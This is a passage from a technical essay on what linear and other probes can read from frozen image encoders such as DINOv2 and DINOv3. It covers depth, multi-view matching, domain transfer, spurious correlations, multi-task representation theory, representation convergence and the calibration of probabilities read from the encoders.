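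The test rooms were also not entirely new to DINOv2. Meta used NYUv2, among other collections, to choose which unlabelled photographs to train it on. On photographs of a few dozen objects, where the test images showed the same objects in other surroundings, DINOv2 got 68.8% of pixels right and CLIP 25.0%. (Depth there runs from 0 at the object's nearest point to 1 at its farthest, so the figures aren't comparable with those for rooms.)

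For calibrated reports, the most interesting part of this readout is its 256 probabilities over distance, but El Banani and colleagues measured only the error of their average. Suppose a dim patch could be a chair 2 metres away or the wall behind it at 6 metres, and the readout gives each a probability of one half. Its estimate is then 4 metres, where there is nothing, although the probabilities would support an honest report about the patch. The readout for surface normals also outputs an uncertainty for every pixel, which the study used to weight the training loss but didn't test against the actual errors.

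### The same object from another side

A system that represents a chair in three dimensions should be able to recognise the same chair leg in two photographs taken from different sides. El Banani and colleagues tested this without training anything. For each point $p$ on the object in one photograph, they found the two points in the other photograph with the most similar vectors, $q_0$ and $q_1$. They then computed

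$$r = 1 - \frac{D(p,q_0)}{D(p,q_1)},$$

where $D$ is the cosine distance between vectors. A high $r$ means that the best match clearly beats the runner-up. They kept the 1,000 matches with the highest $r$ and counted how many landed close to the correct place.

DINOv2's vectors matched 90.6% of these points correctly when the views were less than 30° apart. Over the next three 30° ranges, the figure fell to 69.3%, 45.9% and 32.0%. StableDiffusion scored slightly higher than DINOv2 in the narrowest range but only 11.1% in the widest. In pairs of photographs of rooms, no encoder matched more than 15% of points correctly when the views differed by more than 60°.

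When El Banani and colleagues used StableDiffusion's vectors to match chairs seen from very different angles, the matches mixed up one chair leg with another and one corner of the seat with another. The vectors seem to combine the kind of part with its position in the picture, as in "the leg on the right", but a different leg is on the right when the camera moves to the other side of the chair. An encoder can therefore support good estimates of how far away a surface is but poor judgments of whether two images show the same part of it.

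Choosing the nearest vector is a very weak readout, though, and a stronger one may recover more. *Multi-View Foundation Models* (2025) modifies encoders to process several views together, freezes them, and trains a probe to predict surface normals in a frame of reference shared by all the views. The paper argues that the probe only reads out geometry that is already in the features. This is hard to establish because the probe uses attention to combine the views and could compute some of the geometry itself. The better evidence is the paper's comparison with other methods of improving the features, which scored substantially lower.

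### Rendering a scene from its features

Depth labels come from special cameras, so such tests are limited to places where somebody has taken one. *Feat2GS* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tests against ordinary photographs instead. Its readout turns the vector at each pixel into a *3D Gaussian*, a soft coloured blob with a position, an opacity, a shape and 48 numbers that describe its colour from different directions. A renderer then draws the blobs as a camera would see them.

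1. Take between two and seven photographs of a scene and compute a frozen encoder's vectors for every pixel.
2. Train a two-layer network with 256 units per layer, roughly 100,000 adjustable numbers, to turn these vectors into Gaussians. The training loss is the difference between the rendered images and the photographs.
3. Render the scene from a position that was not among the training views, and compare the result with a real photograph from there.

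The blobs' properties fall into geometry (position, opacity, shape) and texture (colour). In one version of the test, the readout computes the geometry from the encoder's vectors while the optimiser sets the colours freely. Another version does the reverse. Chen and colleagues ran both versions on a baseline with no encoder, in which the readout gets only the photograph's number and the pixel's coordinates and colour.

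On geometry, every encoder easily beat the baseline. On the hardest scenes, the vectors of RADIO, an encoder trained to imitate several others including DINOv2 and CLIP, scored 19.2 decibels, against 15.3 for the baseline. Ten decibels correspond to a tenfold reduction in squared pixel error, so the baseline's squared error was about two and a half times RADIO's. But on texture, the baseline had the best score in decibels on all six collections of scenes, with 18.6 against RADIO's 17.8 on the hardest. The encoders had made colours harder to recover than from the pixels.

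Chen and colleagues offer a likely reason. Self-supervised training often changes an image's colours or blurs it while training the encoder to produce the same vector anyway, so the encoder learns to discard fine details of appearance. MAE, an encoder trained with patches of the image hidden but its colours unchanged, preserved sharper texture than most. A frozen encoder may therefore support a report that somebody is standing between the vans, but be less reliable for reporting the exact shade of her coat.

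CLIP does much better here than in Probe3D. Its geometry scores are about the same as DINOv2's, and slightly higher on the hardest scenes (18.9 against 18.7). Probe3D's readout has to estimate depth in rooms it has never seen, whereas Chen and colleagues train a new readout for each scene. The vectors therefore need only distinguish places within that scene well enough for a small network to assign each one a position. CLIP's vectors could do this without encoding distance in a way that carries over to another room.

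The method also depends indirectly on 3D labels. DUSt3R, a separate network trained on 3D data, supplies the camera positions and a first estimate of the geometry. The readout trains on that estimate before it trains on the rendering loss. The scores still agree with real 3D measurements where those exist. On one collection with scanned surfaces, the correlation between rendering quality and geometric error had an absolute value of 0.96.

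### Newer encoders, and where to read them

Meta released DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, in 2025 with an added training step that keeps the vectors of individual patches from degrading. In *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (2025), DINOv3 generalised to new viewpoints better than the other encoders compared, including DINOv2 and the original DINO. The ranking shows progress on the weakness that Probe3D exposed but doesn't measure how much of it remains. *SOCO* (2026) extends Probe3D's tests to DINOv3 and adds others, including a linear probe for the direction an object is viewed from.

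Depth estimates have also improved. In *Last-Layer-Centric Feature Recombination* (2026), a depth estimator built on the base-size DINOv3 gets 96.4% of NYUv2 pixels right by the same criterion, and one built on the large version gets 98.1%. Both scores come from complete depth estimators, the smaller of which adds about 34 million parameters to the encoder's 86 million, so they show more about what engineers can build on DINOv3 than about what a simple readout finds in it. The paper's method of recombining layers raised the smaller model's score by only 0.1 percentage points.

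Meta's V-JEPA 2 learns from video by predicting the vectors of hidden parts of a clip. *Slot-JEPA* (2026) tests how well its successor, V-JEPA 2.1, represents what kind of thing each part of an image belongs to. It uses labels to train a single linear layer on the frozen base-size encoder, with about 16,000 weights for the 21 classes of the Pascal VOC collection. The predicted regions overlapped the true ones by 72.1% on average on Pascal VOC, and by 35.5% on ADE20K, which has many more classes. Further training that organises the representation around objects raised these figures to 75.1% and 38.9%. *DepState-JEPA* (2026) also uses a linear layer, to read depth from V-JEPA 2 and 2.1, so the labels adjust far fewer weights than in Probe3D. *Slot-JEPA* also tests a depth probe trained on NYUv2 on rooms from another collection, SUN RGB-D, which is the check that matters most for reports about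 new places.

All of these studies had to choose which part of the network to read. The 2025 paper that introduced Meta's Perception Encoder, which learns from images and captions, reports that the best visual embeddings are not at the output of the network. Findings differ for other kinds of encoder. Odonnat and colleagues recount that earlier work found the final layer best for DINOv2, and the DINOv3 paper reports that classification accuracy rises smoothly towards the end of the network.

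Their own linear probes, trained with labels, suggest that the best place to probe an encoder depends on the images. For ordinary photographs, such as those of pets or flowers, the last layer's output is the usual choice and works nearly as well as any other. Probing elsewhere in the encoder helps more the further the images are from what it probably saw in training (a rank correlation of 0.87 across datasets). On quick drawings, searching for a better place to probe adds seven points for DINOv3, and it helped with DINOv2 too.

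The best place to probe was inside a transformer layer in 65% of the combinations of model and dataset. The layer expands each vector to a longer list of numbers, sets many of them close to zero and compresses the rest again, and probes did best on the expanded list. Part of the advantage may come from the probe and not from the encoder, because a longer list gives a linear probe more weights to adjust. Still, the expanded list in the last layer beat the standard choice in 64% of cases, and an investigator can use it without searching for the best location.

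Odonnat and colleagues also trained probes on clean images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and tested them on damaged copies. This test is closer to using a camera in rain or at night, because the probes were trained without any labeled examples of damaged images.

| Encoder | Clean | Motion blur | Speckle noise | Speckle noise, best location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
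| ViT, trained with class labels | 94.9% | 79.5% | 74.5% | 78.0% |
| AIMv2 | 98.1% | 87.5% | 76.2% | 80.6% |
| DINOv2 | 99.0% | 87.4% | 85.3% | 87.3% |
| DINOv3 | 98.8% | 87.5% | 88.4% | 88.9% |

On clean images, the three newer encoders are within a point of each other. With speckle noise, they are 12 points apart, so a test on clean images would have been little help in deciding which one to trust. As the damage got worse, the best layer moved earlier in the network and the gain from using it grew. Later layers seem to lose some of the information about a damaged image that earlier layers keep. But the last column is again an upper bound, because a system in use has no labels for damaged images to help it choose the layer.

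### X-rays, cells and satellites

Medical images are a harder test because none of these encoders was deliberately trained on them. Tayebi Arasteh, Shaigan and colleagues (2025), in *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification*, used 816,183 chest X-rays from seven collections in four countries. They used labels to train linear probes on the frozen 7-billion-parameter DINOv3, and compared these with fully fine-tuned networks of 86 to 89 million parameters. The fine-tuned networks did better, although the frozen one is about 80 times as large.

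One reason may be that the signs a radiologist looks for are small. No encoder can detect a nodule that disappears when the image is shrunk. When Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues raised the resolution of the images given to the adapted networks from 224 to 512 pixels a side, detection improved most for small spots and findings defined by a boundary, and hardly changed for large structures. Raising it to 1,024 pixels rarely helped further.

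In *Who Needs Labels?*, Gardès, Yi and colleagues (2026) compare frozen and adapted encoders in four fields. They use labels to train a readout with 2.7 million weights, which attends to the patches in the encoder's last four layers. The encoder is either DINOv3, with 306 million parameters, or a similarly sized version of SigLIP 2, which Google trained on images and captions. For the columns headed "adapted", they first continue training the encoder on images from the field, then freeze it again. The extra training uses no labels for the task, only records that came with the images, such as the region a satellite photograph shows.

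| Task and measure | DINOv3, frozen | DINOv3, all weights trained on the task | DINOv3, adapted | SigLIP 2, frozen | SigLIP 2, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land use in satellite images, accuracy in the worst group | 45.0 | 40.5 | 53.3 | 30.0 | 36.8 |
| Animals in wildlife cameras, F1 | 51.4 | 43.4 | 52.9 | 11.3 | 21.4 |
| Findings in chest X-rays, AUROC × 100 | 75.9 | 80.7 | 81.7 | 71.5 | 79.7 |
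| Location of proteins in cells, F1 | 42.2 | 52.6 | 61.2 | 38.0 | 47.3 |

(F1 combines missed cases and false alarms into one score, with 100 as the best.)

The X-ray result agrees with that of Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues. A network of the same size trained from scratch on the X-rays reached 76.8, slightly more than the frozen DINOv3. For this task, DINOv3's pretraining on a large collection of photographs gave no advantage over training from scratch with enough labelled X-rays.

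The satellite test images come from later years than the training images, and the wildlife test images come from cameras at other sites, as they would in real use. On both, the frozen DINOv3 beat the version with all weights trained on the task. Training on the task can fit the encoder to the places in the training set and remove information it would need elsewhere. The choice of encoder mattered more than whether its weights were frozen or trained. With the same kind of readout, SigLIP 2 scored 11.3 on the wildlife images and DINOv3 scored 51.4.

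SigLIP 2's worst-group accuracy of 30.0% means that seven out of ten answers are wrong in the group of images where the readout does worst. Adaptation reduces this to a little over six in ten. A land-use report that gave only overall accuracy would mislead people about that group, even if its probabilities were calibrated over the whole set.

Gardès and colleagues also tested a readout on the cell images that needs no training. It assigns each image the most common protein location among its nearest neighbours in the encoder's space. This was right 4% of the time on DINOv3's original vectors and 83% after adaptation. The trained readout still reached an F1 of 42.2 on the original vectors. The two scores use different images and measures, but they fit the distinction between decodable and easily decodable. DINOv3's vectors contained some information about where the proteins were, but extracting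 it took millions of weights and many labels. Odonnat and colleagues tested DINOv3 on RxRx1, another collection of microscope images, where the task is to identify which of more than a thousand genetic treatments the cells received. They got 5.1% from the last layer and 10.0% from the best location in the model, which are both far above chance but much too low to rely on.

Some tasks don't require adapting the encoder. Gardès and colleagues adapted DINOv3 to one satellite collection, then trained a readout on a second collection, where the task is to map land cover. The adapted encoder scored 62.3 and the frozen DINOv3 scored 62.0, so the frozen model already encoded nearly all the information this readout could use.

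Unlike these encoders, Tessera takes a year of satellite measurements, both radar and optical, and compresses them into one vector for each small square of ground. Researchers can download the vectors without running the encoder. *Temporal Sensitivity Analysis of Tessera Embeddings* (2026) reads them with a linear probe for some tasks. For maps of crops and land cover, the paper finds a linear probe too limited because it treats each square independently of its neighbours. It trains a U-Net instead, a convolutional network that takes in the surrounding area. Squares in the same field usually hold the same crop, so the U-Net can use the surrounding squares to correct a doubtful one. This improves the map, but part of the map's accuracy comes from the U-Net and the labels it was trained on, not from what Tessera encoded about the square.

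## When does a representation learned for one task carry over to a new question?

DINOv2's vectors supported good depth estimates even though its training used no distances, but such a result is not guaranteed. Suppose engineers train a network only to separate streets with pedestrians from streets without. The loss is the same whether or not the vectors encode the colour of the vans, so the network may discard the colour. In the extreme case, all streets with a pedestrian would share one vector and all other streets another. The network would still separate the streets perfectly, but no readout could recover anything else about them from the vectors, such as the colour of the vans.

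Researchers call a tendency towards this state neural collapse. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) looked for it in classifiers trained for the usual length of time on two image and two text collections, and it did not seem to occur. Ordinary classifiers apparently keep more information than their labels require. A more common problem is that the classifier relies on something that merely accompanies the label. In one well-known case, networks trained to recognise pneumonia in chest X-rays relied on metal tokens that differed between hospitals.

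### Birds on the wrong background

Waterbirds, the standard test for such shortcuts, consists of photographs of birds pasted onto pictures of land or water. A model must classify each bird as a landbird or a waterbird. The background matches the bird in all but 240 of the 4,795 training images (95%). Researchers divide the images into four groups by bird type and background, and report accuracy in the group where the model does worst, because average accuracy can be high even when the model fails on the rare combinations.

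In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained ResNet-50 networks on several versions of this collection. They tested each network on birds with backgrounds and on birds against plain grey.

| Training images | Worst group, with backgrounds | Worst group, grey |
|---|---|---|
| 50% on matching background | 91.9% | 94.7% |
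| 95% on matching background | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% on matching background | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Grey background only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The network in the third row was trained without any birds on the wrong background, and its worst-group accuracy on images with backgrounds was below chance. On grey, it did almost as well as the network trained on grey, so it had features for the birds but gave too much weight to the background. The last row shows a different problem, which is that unfamiliar backgrounds can lower accuracy even if the training data contain no background cue.

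A short calculation shows why training favours the background. Suppose that landbirds and waterbirds are equally common, and that the bird's appearance $a$ and the background $b$ are independent once the type of bird is fixed. Bayes' rule then gives the odds of a waterbird as

$$\frac{P(\text{water} \mid a,b)}{P(\text{land} \mid a,b)} = \frac{P(a \mid \text{water})}{P(a \mid \text{land})} \times \frac{P(b \mid \text{water})}{P(b \mid \text{land})}.$$

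Say the bird's shape favours a waterbird by 4 to 1, but it stands on land. In the training set, a land background is 19 times as common behind a landbird. The odds are therefore 4 to 19, a probability of 17%. This is the calibrated answer for the training set, where 17% of such images do show waterbirds. In a collection where the background is unrelated to the bird, the second factor is 1 and the calibrated answer is 80%. Kirichenko and colleagues found that their networks' outputs on Waterbirds have roughly this form, with one score for the bird added to another for the background. (Adding scores corresponds to multiplying odds.)

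### Retraining the last layer

If the network already has features for the bird, changing the weights in its last layer may be enough. Kirichenko and colleagues freeze the rest of the network and fit a new last layer on a small set of images with equal numbers from each group. The new layer is a linear probe whose output is used as the network's answer. On standard tests of spurious cues, this method matched or outperformed the best existing methods, most of which retrain the whole network. A network can therefore give bad outputs even when its representation is usable.

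The ResNet-50 was pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, so it may have learned its bird features before it was trained on Waterbirds. Kirichenko and colleagues also tested networks without pretraining. Each image had a handwritten 0 or 1 in its top half and a harder picture in its bottom half. When the top half always agreed with the label in training, the network ignored the bottom half and got 0% in the worst group. A logistic regression on its features could still classify the bottom half with high accuracy when it showed another digit or a piece of clothing, but much less accurately when it showed a car or truck. When the top half disagreed with the label in 1% of the training images, the features supported nearly the best possible accuracy on all three kinds of picture. Hermann and Lampinen had constructed cases in which networks suppress a predictive feature,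 and the car-and-truck result suggests that this happens when the easy cue always matches the label and the other feature is much harder to learn.

The repair also depends on the new data. Hill and colleagues found that retraining did not improve on the original network when the held-out images had the same proportions of the four groups as the training set, but helped a great deal when the proportions were better. Earlier work had reported a benefit even with the same imbalance. An engineer needs labels for the misleading cue or an indirect way to find images where that cue fails, such as giving more weight to images the original network gets wrong. Without either, a readout for a new question can pick up the old shortcut.

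### Why many tasks may succeed where one fails

Last-layer retraining can use only the information the encoder kept. *When do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (Zhang, Chen and Chen, 2025) proves, for an idealised case, when training should produce a representation of the facts behind the data.

In the paper's model, a scene consists of $d$ hidden facts $z_1, \dots, z_d$, each $+1$ or $-1$, such as whether a pedestrian is present and whether it is night. An invertible function turns these facts into an image $x$. A task $h$ assigns a number to every image. A network can compute $h$ directly from the pixels, or first compute a representation $\Phi(x)$ and then apply a readout $g$. Both routes give identical outputs, so they fit the training data equally well. Which one the network learns therefore has to depend on its bias towards simple solutions.

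To measure simplicity, Zhang and colleagues use the fact that every function of $\pm 1$ variables is a weighted sum of products of those variables:

$$f(x) = \sum_S c_S \prod_{i \in S} x_i .$$

The *degree* of $f$ is the number of variables in the longest product with a nonzero weight. For example, the function that is 1 when two variables are equal and 0 otherwise is $(1 + x_1x_2)/2$, so its degree is 2. The degree of a function with several outputs is the sum of the degrees of its outputs, and the total degree of a two-step solution is $\deg(g) + \deg(\Phi)$. A model has a *low-degree bias* if it learns the solution with the lowest total degree among those that fit the data. Earlier experiments found that many kinds of network with such inputs tend to learn low-degree solutions.

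For a single task, the single-task theorem states that the direct solution $h^*$ of lowest degree never costs more than a two-step one:

$$\deg(h^*) \le \deg(g) + \deg(\Phi).$$

A full representation of the scene includes facts that the task doesn't need, and representing them takes extra computation. A pedestrian detector that minimised this extra computation would leave out facts it didn't need, such as the weather.

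With $n$ tasks, the network has to compute the representation only once. Let $s_i$ be the amount by which the representation lowers the degree of task $i$. The multi-task theorem states that

$$\text{cost of } n \text{ direct solutions} - \text{cost with shared } \Phi \;\ge\; \sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i - d^2 ,$$

where $d^2$ is the most that the representation itself can cost. If there are ten hidden facts and each task becomes cheaper by 3, the shared representation is certain to win from the 34th task on.

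This theorem doesn't determine which representation is most efficient. If the tasks are drawn uniformly from all possible functions, every representation that preserves the facts is equally efficient on average. But if simple functions of the facts are even slightly more common among the tasks, then as the number of tasks grows without limit, the most efficient representation consists of the hidden facts themselves, though their order and signs may differ. Each entry of the vector then holds one fact, which a linear probe could read with a single weight.

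A street camera violates several of the assumptions:

- The function from facts to images is invertible, so the image determines every fact. A child hidden behind a van is outside the theorem.
- Every combination of facts can occur. In the version of Waterbirds with a perfect correlation, half of the combinations never do.
- There are unlimited tasks, and some ask directly for one of the hidden facts. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that this second condition is often unnecessary.
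- The network solves every task exactly and finds the cheapest solution. Real training guarantees neither.

The architecture also has to suit the tasks. Zhang and colleagues prove that if it doesn't, the representation that is easiest to implement can mix the facts together in a complicated way. Because every task has one correct answer for each image, the theorems have no bearing on whether a readout's probabilities are calibrated.

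Training objectives can be compared by how much easier they become for a network that represents the objects. Copying the input needs no representation, but filling in hidden patches may be much simpler with one. Representing the facts can also make some questions harder to answer, such as how bright a particular pixel is. This is consistent with the rendering tests of Chen and colleagues, in which most encoders scored poorly on texture.

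### Testing how a model learns something new

A conventional probe tests what someone can read from a model's vectors. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, instead examine what a model makes of a new task when it gets only a few examples. Their *inductive-bias probe* works as follows when the world has a finite number of states:

1. Specify the true state $\phi(x)$ behind each input $x$. For a record of moves in a board game, this is the position on the board.
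2. Make up a small task that depends only on the state, for instance by tossing a coin to label each state 0 or 1.
3. Fine-tune a copy of the trained model on a few labelled inputs, and record its predictions $\hat m(x)$ on others.
4. Repeat with new labels. Vafa and colleagues used 100 tasks with 100 examples each.
5. Compare the predictions for pairs of inputs.

If the model extrapolates from the true state, two inputs with the same state should get the same prediction, and inputs with different states should often get different ones. The two scores are

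$$\text{R-IB} = P\bigl(\hat m(x) = \hat m(x') \mid \phi(x) = \phi(x')\bigr),$$

$$\text{D-IB} = 1 - P\bigl(\hat m(x) = \hat m(x') \mid \phi(x) \ne \phi(x')\bigr),$$

which Vafa and colleagues rescale so that 0 means no information and 1 is perfect. A model that always gives the same answer does well on the first score and fails the second. For continuous states, they compare the model's extrapolations with those of an "oracle" that receives the true state.

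In their main experiment, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next positions of planets, using position sequences from 10 million simulated solar systems. On systems it hadn't seen, its predictions had an $R^2$ above 0.9999. In Newtonian mechanics, such orbits follow from masses, relative positions and relative velocities. But when they fine-tuned the transformer on simple functions of these quantities, it often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones.

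They also fine-tuned it to predict the force on a planet, which by Newton's law is proportional to $m_1m_2/r^2$. With 1% of the forces in our solar system as labels, it predicted the rest poorly. After fine-tuning it on thousands of other systems, they used a program to search for formulas that described the predicted forces in five samples. The program found five different laws, including $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$. When an oracle predicted the forces from the true state, the same program found Newton's law all five times.

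One possible objection is that a planet's own mass hardly affects its orbit around a heavy sun, so positions alone don't reveal it. Vafa and colleagues partly addressed this by including two labelled forces from every test system, which leaves only the distance to vary within a system. They also trained a model on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and it did no better. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) attributes the failure to missing inductive biases and identifies three that help repair it. The original transformer received coordinates as tokens with no built-in relation to one another, even for neighbouring positions, and never fully learned a map of space. The experiment is therefore evidence against this design, not against learning physics from sequences in general.

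Results on the board game Othello are also mixed. A transformer trained on records of games predicted a legal move 99.9% of the time, but scored only 0.70 and 0.62 on the two measures. The same architecture without that training scored 0.71 and 0.84. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned another kind of sequence model to output the board, the board it produced often had some squares wrong but the right set of legal moves. The models seem to group boards by which moves are legal, which is what their training required. Although the trained transformer extrapolated poorly from small random tasks, its training did carry over to the question of which colour had more pieces, which it learned to answer with 95.6% accuracy, against 75.4% for the untrained one.

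These are sequence models rather than vision models. Fine-tuning also changes their weights, so a poor score doesn't show that a readout from the frozen vectors would fail. A similar test for an image encoder could assign random labels to street layouts and check whether the predictions for a layout stay the same at night. *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues, 2026) similarly reports that a VLM can fail to recognise a concept that both its image encoder and its language model have learned, if the concept was absent from the paired images and text used to connect them.

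### One map, seven tasks

*Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (Park, 2026) studies how the choice of tasks shapes a representation. It uses a world whose facts are all known, the coordinates of 5,075 cities. Small transformers received only arbitrary codes for the cities and the answers to questions about them. The seven tasks included finding the distance between two cities, the angle formed by three, and whether two line segments cross.

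Linear probes could recover coordinates from most models trained on one task, so a single task is sometimes enough. But the arrangement of the vectors varied greatly. Training on distances produced thread-like structures, and training on angles produced a surface resembling a map. Park compared models with CKA (centred kernel alignment), which compares the similarities that two models assign to all pairs of cities. CKA is 1 if the two sets of similarities match up to scale, even if one model's vectors are a rotated copy of the other's. Models trained on two tasks had much higher CKA with each other than models trained on one, even if they had no task in common. With two or three tasks, CKA levelled off at about 0.85 in the later layers examined. In a model trained on all seven tasks, a map of the world was visible without any probe.

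This fits the multi-task theorem, but the shared map didn't always extend to new places. Park added 100 invented cities in the Atlantic and fine-tuned the seven-task model on questions about them. After training on angles, the model could use the new cities in the other tasks, but after training on distances it could use them only for distances. Training on distances and a second task together often gave worse results than training on the second task alone.

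Park then fitted a linear probe on 4,000 of the original cities and used it to locate the invented ones. Its errors were nearly ten times as large when the fine-tuning had included distances. When the invented cities were included in the original training, the probe located them as well as any others. A probe can therefore work on everything a model learned at first and fail on what it learns later, even though the old representation still looks intact. Park doesn't know why distances have this effect. The result also comes from small models of one architecture in an artificial world.

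### Do different models converge on the same representation?

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the *Platonic representation hypothesis*, which says that as networks grow and learn from more data, whether images or text, their representations converge on a shared model of reality. One reason they gave is that fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few. Park's experiment is a controlled example of this mechanism. If the hypothesis were true of image encoders, the answer to a new question about the world would depend less on which encoder an engineer chose.

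The original evidence came from 1,024 pairs of images and captions from Wikipedia. For each pair $i$, one finds the $k$ most similar images according to a vision model, $N_k^{\text{image}}(i)$, and the $k$ most similar captions according to a language model, $N_k^{\text{text}}(i)$. The agreement is the share of neighbours in common,

$$s_i = \frac{|N_k^{\text{image}}(i) \cap N_k^{\text{text}}(i)|}{k}.$$

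With $k = 10$ nearest neighbours, stronger language models agreed more with vision models. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with many more candidate neighbours. Agreement between the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA fell from 0.135 with 1,024 candidates, where chance is about 0.01, to 0.008 with 15 million. Two vision models or two language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger collections, so having more candidates doesn't by itself explain the drop.

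In a small collection, the nearest neighbours of a photographed car may just be the other vehicles in it. In a large one, the vision model's nearest neighbour can be a car in the same pose, while the language model's is a caption about the same make. When Koepke and colleagues set $k$, the number of neighbours compared, to 1% of the collection's size, agreement remained stable as the collection grew. The models share broad categories but arrange the details differently. Longer captions increased agreement only up to 100–250 words, so missing detail in the text doesn't fully explain the gap. The trend towards greater agreement also didn't continue for recent language models when they were ranked by reasoning benchmarks.

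Gideoni and colleagues object that images and text contain different information, so scale alone won't remove the mismatch. A rotation from one model's vectors to another's would preserve all cosine similarities. But in one example, two city photographs have a similarity of 0.96 in DINOv3, while their captions, one about red buses and the other about an old building with a spire, have a similarity of only 0.44 in a text model. On analogies such as king is to queen as man is to woman, text models had the right concept among their ten best candidates more than 75% of the time, and vision models less than 45%. Many of the concepts are countries or cities, though, which the average of a few photographs can hardly capture. The proofs also leave open a useful approximate map, since they rule out only an exact linear one.

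Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, find that a rotation can approximately map directions in one model to those in another. For each word or image class, they compute the direction in a model's activations that most increases the corresponding output. They then fit a rotation between two models on some words and test it on others. In one experiment, they take the direction from "dog" to "elephant" in a text-only language model, rotate it into a vision-language model (VLM), and add it to the patches of a photograph of a dog. This changes the VLM's answer to "elephant". Rotations also work between language models and image classifiers trained without text. This is stronger evidence than similarity scores, because the rotated directions change the second model's output. It is compatible with the results of Koepke and colleagues, since two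 models can agree on how elephants differ from dogs without agreeing on which two photographs of dogs are most alike.

*Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) interprets the agreement between vision and language models as a common semantic ground that reflects subtle human judgments. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) finds that language models converge mainly in how they process inputs, and most strongly on problems where reasoning fails. It attributes this agreement to shared architecture and data statistics, not to a common model of reality. The same causes could make two image encoders agree on a mistake. If both learned from photographs in which waterbirds are nearly always on water, both may support the answer "landbird" for a duck in a field, so the second answer adds little evidence to the first.

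## Are probabilities read from a frozen representation calibrated?

A linear readout with three classes computes three numbers from the vector of a street photograph. Suppose they are 4 for "pedestrian", 2 for "cyclist" and 1 for "empty road". Such scores are called logits. They can be any size, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$\ell = Wz + b, \qquad p_k = \frac{e^{\ell_k}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j}}.$$

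Here the probabilities are 84%, 11% and 4%. Nothing in the formula ensures that 84 out of 100 such answers are right.

### Temperature scaling

The usual repair is temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues made popular in 2017. It divides every logit by the same positive constant $T$ before the softmax:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{\ell_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j/T}}.$$

With $T = 2$, the three probabilities become 63%, 23% and 14%. The answer is still "pedestrian", but with less confidence. A temperature below 1 makes the readout more confident.

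To choose $T$, an engineer sets aside some labelled images and looks for the value that gives the lowest log loss on them. Suppose there are 100 such images and two classes, and the two logits differ by 4 on every image. The readout then states $\sigma(4)$, or 98%, each time. If it is right on only 88 images, its average log loss is about 0.50 (in natural logarithms). The loss is lowest when $\sigma(4/T) = 0.88$, which gives

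$$T = \frac{4}{\ln(0.88/0.12)} \approx 2.0$$

and a loss of 0.37. The readout now states 88% and is right 88% of the time. But the same constant applies to all images. If the logits for another image differ by 2, its confidence falls from 88% to 73%, even if 88% was correct for images like it.

Recalibration works well on familiar data. In six tests with medical image encoders, *CRS-Bench* (2026) reduced ECE by 54–77% using temperature scaling or one of three more flexible corrections. ECE fell from 0.150 to 0.034 for DINOv2 on retinal photographs. AUROC hardly changed, as expected from a correction that turns System C into System B.

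*SCALE* (2026) trained linear probes on frozen encoders for pathology slides and sorted the test images by how many of seven pathologists agreed on the label. For every model, the calibration error was concentrated in the images that split the pathologists four to three. Doctors would most want a reliable probability for these images, but their labels are also the most doubtful.

### From overconfident to underconfident networks

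Guo and colleagues reported on overconfident networks in 2017. In 2021, Matthias Minderer and colleagues found that newer designs, such as vision transformers, were better calibrated and kept more of their calibration under distribution shift. It seemed that progress in accuracy might also fix calibration.

*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found that three recent networks, including ConvNeXt, were underconfident rather than overconfident. On ImageNet, ConvNeXt was right 86.2% of the time with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.094, while an older vision transformer was right 81.8% of the time with an ECE of 0.038. Temperature scaling reduced these errors to 0.016 and 0.021 respectively, so most of ConvNeXt's disadvantage came from the scale of its logits.

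Results on ImageNet may not generalize to other fields. Hekler and colleagues found that convolutional networks were better calibrated than transformers on four biomedical datasets, regardless of the networks' generation. These were also complete networks trained for their task, so the results are only indirect evidence about readouts from frozen encoders.

### The same vector in another city

Suppose that an encoder computes the same vector $z$ for ten scenes in the city where engineers fitted the readout, and that three of the ten contain a pedestrian. The calibrated probability for $z$ is 30%, and a good readout $f$ states it. The engineers then install the system in another city, where six of every ten scenes with this vector contain a pedestrian. The encoder is frozen and the readout is a fixed function, so the vector and the 30% stay the same:

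$$P_{\text{home}}(Y=1 \mid z) = 0.3, \qquad P_{\text{away}}(Y=1 \mid z) = 0.6, \qquad f(z) = 0.3 \text{ in both}.$$

A readout that receives only $z$ cannot be right in both cities, however large or well trained it is. Calibration is therefore a property of a readout and a population of scenes together, not of a representation alone.

The share could have risen because pedestrians are more common in the second city. By Bayes' rule, the odds of a pedestrian given $z$ are the overall odds multiplied by a factor for how strongly $z$ indicates a pedestrian. If 10% of scenes in the first city contain one, the overall odds are 1 to 9, and a factor of about 3.9 gives odds of 3 to 7. If 28% of scenes in the second city contain one, the same factor gives odds of 6 to 4. An engineer who knows the new base rate can correct every probability by multiplying its odds by 3.5, without labelling any new images.

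The share can also change because a different mix of photographs lies behind the vector. Summing over the photographs $x$ that the encoder maps to $z$,

$$P(Y=1 \mid z) = \sum_{x} P(Y=1 \mid x)\, P(x \mid z).$$

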